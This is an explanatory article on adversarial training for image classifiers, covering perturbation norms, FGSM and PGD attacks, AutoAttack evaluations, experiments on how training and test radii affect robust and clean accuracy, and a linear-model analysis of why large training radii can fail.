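# How the Benefits of Adversarial Training Depend on the Size and Kind of Perturbation

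## What is adversarial training, and how is the size of a perturbation measured?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each input in the way that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input with its correct label. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. The person running the training must set the maximum size of the alterations beforehand, and this limit strongly affects what the trained model can withstand.

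The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it for an image classifier called GoogLeNet by adding a faint pattern that changed each colour value by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the classifier went from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon", according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. The pattern works because an algorithm computed it from the model, whereas random noise rarely has this effect, even when it is much stronger.

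Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift then increases the total. With *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, the total increases by ε × *m* × *n*. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, and even a small image has thousands of them.

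### What the attacker may do

A large enough change can turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, making "gibbon" the correct answer. Defining an adversarial example therefore requires a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual choices. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, as when a malware author wants malware classified as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows none of this and can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. The paper recommends assuming a white-box attacker, following an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

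Researchers usually define an attacker's capabilities by limiting how far the attacker can move an input. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of real attackers, who may rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. They defend it as a necessary test because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in the real world, though a model that resists them may fail there too.

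For the distance, researchers mostly use one of four norms, each of which turns a whole pattern of changes into a single number:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one value. An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter everything at once, as long as no value moves further than the limit.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
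- L0 is the number of values that change at all, however far each one moves. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, associate L∞ and L2 with attacks that make dense changes across the whole image, and L1 and L0 with attacks that make sparse changes in a few places.

### Three datasets and their usual limits

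Three image datasets are common, and each has customary limits on perturbation size. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 throughout, so 8/255 means eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The usual L∞ limit is 0.3, sometimes 0.1.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The usual limits are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.
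- ImageNet holds over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The usual limits are 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2.

These conventions have lasted. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested models at 0.3 on MNIST and at all four of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet limits. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

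The MNIST limit is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so a person can still read a digit after every pixel has moved by a quarter of the full range. The same shift would badly degrade a colour photograph. Whether a limit of 0.3 is large or small therefore depends on the images.

### A worked example

The choice of norm matters at least as much as the number. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all. Here are three ways of altering one, with the size of each alteration in all four norms:

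| Change to the image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | 3,072 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every value moves by about 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 28 | 3,072 |

The L2 figure in the top row is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, and the L1 figure is 8/255 times 3,072 itself.

The customary limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and each allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 just meets the L∞ limit, but the L2 size of that change is 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 just meets the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L∞ limit. For a given L∞ size, the L2 size of a change to a CIFAR-10 image can vary by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. A model could therefore resist every change within the L∞ limit and still fail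 on a change within the L2 limit.

Carlini and colleagues judge a defence only by the robustness claimed for it. If the claim covers L2 changes up to 1.5, a successful L∞ attack does not break the defence. They add that the finding is still important, since it shows that the system may be of limited use in practice.

### Training as a contest between two optimisations

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST digits, giving clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss. With an L∞ limit of 0.25, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the same amount. The error rate was still 86.2%, so the benefit came from choosing the direction of the changes.

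The modern form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the whole procedure as one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, such as all those with an L∞ size of at most 8/255. L is the loss, which increases as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

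The inner maximization represents an attacker who, with the weights held fixed, looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, an attack computes perturbations against the current weights, and one training step then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the model has changed. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the weight gradient at the worst-case point, but only for smooth functions and an exact maximum. Neural networks don't fully satisfy either condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

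If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every input, no allowed perturbation could fool the model. The formula does not cover perturbations outside S.

### Finding the worst perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so training relies on approximate attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from the 2014 paper:

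$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

It first runs the image through the model and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, rather than the weights as in ordinary training. The gradient's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Using only the signs, it moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This gives the worst possible L∞ perturbation of size ε for a linear model, but only an estimate of it for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image and the loss may curve along the way.

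Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. It takes a step of size α along the sign of the gradient, then projects the result by moving any value more than ε from the original back to the boundary. It then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, all in units of 1/255. Seven steps can move a value 14 units, which is most of the way across the 16-unit-wide region.

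PGD might still get stuck on a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Training with *k* steps of PGD takes about *k* + 1 times as much computing time as ordinary training, so about eight times as much in the CIFAR-10 case.

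Testing with only a one-step attack can make a model seem far more robust than it is. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet model on one-step attacks. It classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack of size 8/255, but a nearly identical model classified only 3.0% correctly under a many-step attack of the same size.

### Two radii and two kinds of accuracy

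Any experiment sets the limit ε twice, once for training and once for testing. The training radius, ε_train, is the largest perturbation used while the model learns. The test radius, ε_test, is the largest perturbation allowed to the attacker afterwards. Many papers set them equal, but they can differ. For example, a model trained at 8/255 can be tested against an attacker limited to 2/255 or 16/255. Most questions about how much adversarial training helps are about how results change when one radius varies and the other is fixed.

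Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the test radius. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a test radius of 8/255, the same model's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

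Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to make such figures comparable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a second such version with a different loss, designed to keep working when the model is extremely confident;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients.

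An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models this way. In 48 cases robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and in 13 of those it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The Mądry model did comparatively well, at 44.04%. Scores have since risen considerably. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

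A single robust accuracy describes only one test radius, so Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robust accuracy against the test radius to give a robustness curve. For each test image, there is a smallest perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than ε. At ε = 0, the height is the clean accuracy. As ε grows, the true curve can only stay level or fall, because an attacker with a larger limit can still use every smaller perturbation.

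Accuracy against FGSM need not fall as the perturbation size grows, because FGSM always takes the full step. Kurakin and colleagues found that an undefended ImageNet model had 27.2% accuracy against a similar one-step attack of size 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. They also report that models trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size, and they recommend drawing a new size at random for each training image.

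### The claim of a "sweet-spot"

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) argued that adversarial training works only within a limited "sweet-spot", and that weight decay, a penalty on the size of a model's weights, is the sounder method. The paper claimed that the gains from adversarial training stop when the training perturbations become large, and that training against one kind of perturbation makes the model vulnerable to other kinds, possibly even at small sizes. These two claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other.

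## At which perturbation sizes does adversarial training help?

To check whether the gains stop at large training perturbations, researchers have to train many copies of the same network, each at a different radius, and attack every copy at several radii. The gain at a given test radius is the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model minus that of a model trained only on clean images. Several groups have run such experiments with the L∞ norm in both training and testing, so that only the perturbation size varies.

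### A sweep over training and test radii

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained thirteen copies of ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. One copy was undefended, and the others had training radii of 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 12/255. The steps of the training attack grew in proportion to the radius, so the attack could cover a large region as well as a small one. Each copy then faced twenty steps of PGD at a range of test radii. Here are the accuracies for some of the copies, in percent:

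| Training radius | Clean | Test radius 2/255 | Test radius 4/255 | Test radius 8/255 | Test radius 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 18.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2/255 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| 4/255 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 65.5 | 36.2 | 15.5 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 31.2 |
| 12/255 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 52.5 | 39.3 |

The best training radius is somewhat larger than the test radius, the limit on the attacker's perturbations. For test radii of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (in units of 1/255), the best training radii were 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Training at a still larger radius makes the model worse. Against an attacker limited to 2/255, the model trained at 12/255 scores eight points lower than the one trained at 4/255.

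The paper gives the best training radius for a test radius of 6/255 as 11/255 in its main text and 9/255 in its appendix, but the accuracies in its table peak at 10/255. The disagreement hardly matters, because all the models trained at 8/255 or more scored between 58.6% and 59.1% on this test, and sampling error alone is about half a percentage point with 10,000 test images. The training radius therefore doesn't have to be chosen exactly.

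For test radii of 8/255 and above, the ResNet18 trained at 12/255 did best. That was the largest radius in the sweep, so the true optimum may be larger. Sridhar and colleagues also trained a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, at even-numbered radii and did find a peak. Against perturbations of radius 8/255, its accuracy was 55.8% when trained at 10/255 and 54.7% when trained at 12/255.

Sridhar and colleagues call the pattern surprising. Every perturbation of size 2/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so the model trained at the largest radius would resist all smaller attacks best if its training succeeded. But it withstands attacks of size 12/255 on only 39% of test images. Training pushes it to resist large perturbations on images where it mostly can't, apparently at the expense of images that a model trained at a smaller radius would have classified correctly.

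Training at a radius slightly above the attacker's can work better than an exact match, plausibly because training moves the model's decision boundaries away from the training images, and new images tend to lie closer to those boundaries. The larger radius partly compensates for this. Sridhar and colleagues apply the idea in a method they call "overdesigning", in which the defender trains models at increasing radii above the expected attack size and stops when the error on held-out images begins to rise. The method requires training several models, and it only works if the defender knows roughly how large the attack will be.

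### Do the clean accuracies match the text?

The clean accuracies of these models differ by up to 5.6 points, although the main text describes them as similar, at around 85%. In the appendix, they rise from 85.6% for the undefended model to 88.8% at a training radius of 2/255, then fall to 83.2% at 9/255. This spread is about as large as many of the differences in robust accuracy. For example, at a test radius of 2/255, the model trained at 12/255 is 8.1 points less accurate than the one trained at 4/255. It is already 4.6 points less accurate on clean images, so more than half of the gap is not due to attacks.

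Some of the clean accuracies also look too low for their models. An undefended ResNet18 should do much better than 85.6%, since Bunzel lists 93.0% as the standard figure for the architecture. Sridhar and colleagues report 85.5% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report 94.8%. The undefended models in the 2022 sweep were trained for 50 passes over the data, and the others for 200. The apparent three-point gain in clean accuracy from mild adversarial training is therefore probably due to a weak baseline.

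The accuracy of the model trained at 12/255 drops by 12.5 points between clean images and a test radius of 2/255, but by only six or seven points for each further 2/255. The models trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 don't have this steep initial drop. If the 12/255 model followed their pattern, its clean accuracy would be around 77% instead of 83.5%. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the sweep may understate how much a large training radius reduces accuracy on clean images.

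### What happens just beyond the training radius

A defender usually fixes the training radius once and cannot control the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, accuracy declines gradually as the attack grows. The accuracy of the model trained at 4/255 falls from 65.5% at that radius to 36.2% at twice the radius and 15.5% at three times.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, measured the decline on three datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They were proposing a method of their own, but they also tested standard adversarial training as a baseline. These are the baseline's error rates when it trained only on adversarial examples:

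| Dataset | Training radius | Robust error at that radius | Larger test radius | Robust error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.4 | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 48.3% | 0.06 | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 59.9% | 0.06 | 90.3% |

The MNIST model goes from nearly perfect to useless when the attacker's limit increases by a third. On CIFAR-10, the limit nearly doubles, from about 8/255 to about 15/255, and the model still withstands the attack on roughly a tenth of the images. Its accuracy also had less room to fall, since it already failed on most images at its training radius.

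Stutz and colleagues let every model, including the baseline, reject inputs on which it has low confidence, so these errors are not 100 minus the robust accuracy. They set each model's confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly, and counted an error only if some allowed perturbation produced a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. The percentage excludes images that the attacker could not get past the threshold, but these are few, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged and almost all correctly classified images pass. The threshold makes the attacker's task harder than in an ordinary test, but the MNIST model still failed completely at 0.4.

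The attacks were also unusually thorough. For each of 1,000 test images, Stutz and colleagues ran several attacks with many restarts and kept the most successful result.

They explain the drop by noting that training requires high confidence in the correct answer inside the training radius and nothing outside it, so errors can begin immediately past the boundary. This explains why robustness isn't guaranteed at larger sizes, but not why the decline is abrupt on MNIST and gradual on CIFAR-10.

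Models attacked beyond their training radius can differ widely in accuracy. In the 2022 sweep, under an attack of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 model trained at 2/255 keeps 19% accuracy and the one trained at 4/255 keeps 36%. This suggests that, for CIFAR-10, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) put it too strongly when they remark in passing, in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, that all their defences tend to be similarly weak once the test radius exceeds the training radius.

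### Doubling the training radius

If an attacker may use perturbations of 16/255, the obvious response is to train at 16/255. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with four existing methods before proposing one of their own:

- PGD training is the standard procedure of Mądry and colleagues.
- FAT, or friendly adversarial training, stops the attack on an image early, once the model has misclassified it a certain number of times. The allowed number increases during training.
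- TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its perturbed copy.
- AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, adds a step to TRADES. Before each update, it shifts the model's weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, which favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights.

They trained each method at 8/255 and at 16/255. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent; GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack.

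| Method | Training radius | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 15.8 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.2 | 26.7 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4 | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3 | 47.3 | 22.9 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 19.3 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.1 | 10.1 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.9 | 19.7 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6 | 40.6 | 15.9 |

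PGD training and FAT show the expected trade-off. With the larger training radius, PGD training gains 11 points against attacks of 16/255 but loses 16 points of clean accuracy and about two points against attacks of 8/255. Someone who expects attacks of 16/255 might accept those losses.

Training at 16/255 makes TRADES and AWP worse on every measure, including accuracy at 16/255, where TRADES loses nearly half its accuracy. The pattern is the same under the gradient-free Square Attack at this size, where TRADES falls from 27.8% to 18.9% while PGD training rises from 26.5% to 32.3%. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of gradient-based attacks.

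Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255, a perturbed image of a frog can begin to look like a deer, but the model must still learn to label it a frog. This conflict may well contribute, but it can't fully explain why TRADES fails, because PGD training uses the same images and labels and reaches more than twice the robust accuracy at 16/255. The optimization itself probably contributes too. The training radius at which adversarial training stops working on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the method, since at 16/255 two methods still benefit from the larger radius and two don't.

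The two 2022 papers are also roughly consistent. Against perturbations of radius 8/255, Sridhar and colleagues found that training at 12/255 helped with ResNet18, while Addepalli and colleagues found that PGD training at 16/255 hurt slightly. Together, these results suggest that the best training radius for resisting 8/255 is between 8/255 and 16/255, although differences in networks, training and attacks allow only a loose comparison.

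### A smaller increase and a stronger test

Sridhar and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD. A more recent comparison suggests that much of the benefit of a slightly larger training radius disappears under AutoAttack, a harder test. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared training at 8/255 throughout with a schedule that switches to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. They used PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet18, and tried the schedule with ReBAT, which averages the model's weights during training, and with RPAT++, their extension of ReBAT.

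| Method | Later training radius | Clean | 20-step PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 8/255 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 50.7 |
| ReBAT | 10/255 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 50.9 |
| RPAT++ | 8/255 | 82.6 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| RPAT++ | 10/255 | 79.3 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

Against PGD, the larger radius adds about one point of accuracy for ReBAT and 0.8 for RPAT++. Against AutoAttack, it adds only about 0.2. It also lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points for ReBAT and 3.4 for RPAT++. Wang and Liu advise against using the larger radius as a default.

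The larger radius also helped in the earlier sweep, where moving from 8/255 to 10/255 added 2.3 points against PGD. The methods differ, and the 2025 experiment used the larger radius only in the later part of training, so its result doesn't refute the earlier one. But the case for overdesigning at 8/255 looks much weaker under AutoAttack, and the margins in the 2022 table might shrink under a stronger attack. The larger differences in that table, such as the 33 points between training at 2/255 and at 12/255 when the attack is 8/255, are less likely to depend on the choice of attack.

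### Accuracy at 8/255 in late 2026

Choosing the radius well raises robust accuracy by a few points at most, and other choices have mattered more. In Bunzel's July 2026 survey, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a mean of 53.4% across the 98 models that the survey takes from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 74.97%, close to the top score, and a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%. The model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It was trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from an image generator. A smaller version with a shorter training run reached 71.3%. Making the model larger added about one point, and tripling the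 length of the smaller model's training added slightly more. Training the larger model for even longer gave the final score.

The extra images made the largest difference. In a separate test with the smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of generated images while keeping the training radius fixed. Without generated images, accuracy was 56.9% against forty steps of PGD and 77.2% on clean images. With nine generated images for every real one, both rose by about 17 points, to 73.8% and 94.4%.

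Progress has been slower for small networks. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports 48.6% for ordinary PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet18 trained with a fast method. In its comparison, only a many-step method did better, and that method requires several times as much computation.

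The top model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, but attacks of 8/255 can still fool it on about 18% of all images that it would otherwise get right. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision.

The improvements also make the older sweeps less applicable to newer models. Sridhar and colleagues used fairly small networks and did not train them on tens of millions of generated images. A larger model trained on more data might tolerate a larger training radius before losing accuracy at smaller perturbation sizes, or its best training radius might be closer to the attacker's because it has a smaller shortfall in robustness to make up.

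### Shrinking, vanishing and making things worse

Saying that adversarial training is useful over a limited range of perturbation sizes can mean that, outside that range, the gain shrinks, the gain disappears, or the trained model does worse than an undefended one. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

The gain from adversarial training shrinks at large perturbation sizes. For the ResNet18 trained at 8/255, it was 59 points at a test radius of 2/255, 67 points at 4/255, 49 points at 8/255 and 31 points at 12/255. The gain is smaller at 2/255 than at 4/255 because the undefended model still gets some images right against the weakest attack. Even when the training radius matches the test radius, accuracy falls from 78% at 2/255 to 39% at 12/255.

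The gain from adversarial training can vanish when the attack radius grows and the training radius stays fixed. In the MNIST experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the trained and undefended models both had 100% error at an attack radius of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the gain of the ResNet18 trained at 2/255 fell to four points at 12/255. But Galloway and colleagues made their claim about large training perturbations, and a large training radius did not remove the gain in any of the CIFAR-10 experiments up to 16/255. TRADES, the worst case, still had 35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after training at 16/255.

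An undefended network has almost no accuracy left at that size. Wang and colleagues measured 0% under PGD in 2019, and Salvatore and colleagues list 0% under AutoAttack for a network with 94.8% clean accuracy. An adversarially trained model can't score below 0%, so within the L∞ norm it can do worse than an undefended model only where the undefended model still classifies some images correctly, which is on clean images and under very small attacks. In the 2022 sweep, accuracy at 2/255 was 18% for the undefended ResNet18 and 2% for the undefended WideResNet. For the models in that sweep, adversarial training therefore starts to help on CIFAR-10 at some size below 2/255.

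The loss on clean images can still outweigh the gain if attacks are rare. Suppose an undefended network has 93% clean accuracy and misclassifies every image attacked at 8/255. By Addepalli and colleagues' figures, PGD training at 8/255 gives higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 20% of the inputs. With PGD training at 16/255, the break-even point is about 38%. For the top model in Bunzel's survey, compared with the best undefended accuracy of 99.5%, it is about 7%. These break-even points apply when all mistakes are equally harmful. A defender who fears a few very damaging attacks would accept adversarial training at a lower attack rate.

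## Why can a large training radius ruin even a linear model?

Galloway and colleagues based their claim about large training perturbations on logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. For this model, a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, and the training loss has no poor local minima. If a large radius ruins the model, the cause must therefore be the training objective, not a weak attack or an unlucky starting point.

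### Scaling the loss and shifting the examples

Logistic regression adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum of the input values. The sign of this score, *w·x* + *b*, is the model's answer. If the two classes have labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, then *y* times the score is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The training loss on one example is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\big)$$

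The loss is close to zero when the model is confidently right, 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the score is zero, and roughly proportional to the size of the score when the model is confidently wrong.

Galloway and colleagues write the score as ‖*w*‖ × *d(x)*, where ‖*w*‖ is the L2 length of the weights and *d(x)* is the distance from *x* to the model's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Doubling the weights and the bias leaves the boundary and the model's answers unchanged, but it doubles every score and so changes the loss.

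Weight decay adds a penalty on ‖*w*‖, which favours short weights. With short weights, the loss rises gently across the boundary, and even examples well inside the correct region contribute to it. With long weights, the loss is almost zero on the correct side and climbs steeply on the wrong side. Weight decay therefore rescales the loss but does not move the examples.

Adversarial training does move them. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε does the most harm by pushing *x* straight towards the boundary, and across it if ε is large enough. This lowers *y·d(x)* by exactly ε, so the loss becomes

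$$L_\varepsilon = \log\big(1 + e^{-\|w\|\,(y\,d(x) - \varepsilon)}\big)$$

An L∞ attacker likewise lowers *y* times the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this shift into the training loss in 2014, but their formula puts the label in the wrong place and would reward large weights on one of the two classes. Galloway and colleagues corrected it. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, for any norm and practically any convex loss, the worst attack shifts a linear model's score by ε times a matching norm of the weights.

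### When longer weights stop helping

Suppose every example of both classes lies on the right side of the boundary, at distance 1 from it. The loss then depends only on the length of the weights and the training radius:

| Length of the weights | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
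| 8 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 4.018 |

With weights of length 4, the loss is 0.018 without an attack, 0.127 at a radius of 0.5 and 2.127 at a radius of 1.5. At 0.5, the perturbed examples are still on the correct side of the decision boundary, and longer weights reduce the loss further. At 1.5, they are on the wrong side, and longer weights make the model more confident in wrong answers. The lowest loss at that radius is 0.693, which requires zero weights, so the model gives each class a probability of 50% for every input.

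In real data, examples lie at different distances from the boundary, so some cross it at smaller radii than others. If the two classes have equal numbers of examples, zero weights become optimal once the radius reaches half the distance between the two class averages, measured in the attacker's norm. A small step away from zero weights lowers the loss in proportion to the average of *y* times the score, but also raises it in proportion to ε times the length of the weights. Once the radius is that large, the attacker can move both class averages to their midpoint, and the increase is at least as large as the decrease in every direction. Because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, larger steps can't help if no small step does.

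### A penalty that sometimes fades

Adversarial training of a linear model is closely related to weight decay. Its gradient is the gradient of ordinary training on the shifted scores plus the gradient of a penalty on the weights. The strength of the penalty is ε times the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on perturbed examples. This probability is one half when the weights are zero, and it approaches zero if the model becomes confidently right on all the perturbed examples.

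Goodfellow and colleagues saw the fading of the adversarial penalty as an advantage over L1 weight decay, which keeps penalizing the weights however well the model performs. On MNIST, where adversarial training at 0.25 had worked well, an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept a network's training error above 5%. They also warned that the adversarial penalty might not fade, and that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

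Galloway and colleagues objected that confident, correct predictions are possible only at small radii. In their logistic regression experiments, the penalty did not disappear. The formula supports both views, since the penalty fades where the perturbed classes are still separable and persists where they overlap.

One reason they gave for preferring weight decay is that it stays stable at every strength. That stability depends on the form of the penalty. Their paper writes it as λ‖*w*‖, and in the worked example any λ of at least 0.5 would make zero weights optimal, just as a radius of 1 or more does. Practitioners usually penalize the squared length instead, which never makes zero weights optimal in this example. Even with λ = 10, the optimal length of *w* is about 0.025. The scores are tiny, but their signs are right, so the model still classifies every example correctly.

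### Slow training at small radii

As long as some straight boundary separates all the perturbed examples, longer weights always reduce the loss, so the weights never settle at a final value and only their direction converges. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that, in this case, gradient descent with any constant step size under L∞ attacks approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin around the perturbed examples. This direction depends on the training radius, so adversarial training leads to a different boundary from ordinary training even when both fit the data perfectly.

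Convergence is extremely slow. After *t* steps, the error in the direction shrinks like ln ln *t* / ln *t*, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. Feng and Paudice gave a dataset of two examples on which the error approaches this ratio. They also showed that, for every positive radius and every fixed number of steps, some dataset keeps the loss above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius. On such data, the loss rises at infinitely many steps, whereas in ordinary training it eventually falls steadily.

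These are worst-case datasets, and typical ones may behave better. Still, the 2026 theorems show that some instability is possible at any radius, whereas Galloway and colleagues attributed it to too large a radius.

### Telling 3s from 7s

Galloway and colleagues tested their argument in 2018 on a task from the 2014 paper, telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a given size, so accuracy under FGSM is the true robust accuracy. The initial weights of the weight-decay model in the table were the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. All figures are in percent, and those for FGSM training are approximate.

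| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only (2014 result) | 98.4 | 1 |
| L2 weight decay | 96 | 41 |
| FGSM training at 0.25 | 96 | 71 |

At a radius of 0.25, adversarial training raised robust accuracy against the attack it was meant for by 70 points and lowered clean accuracy by only two or three. This radius is fairly large, since the customary limit for MNIST is 0.3. Training always reached the same weights, even when it started from the point chosen for the weight-decay model and used weight decay.

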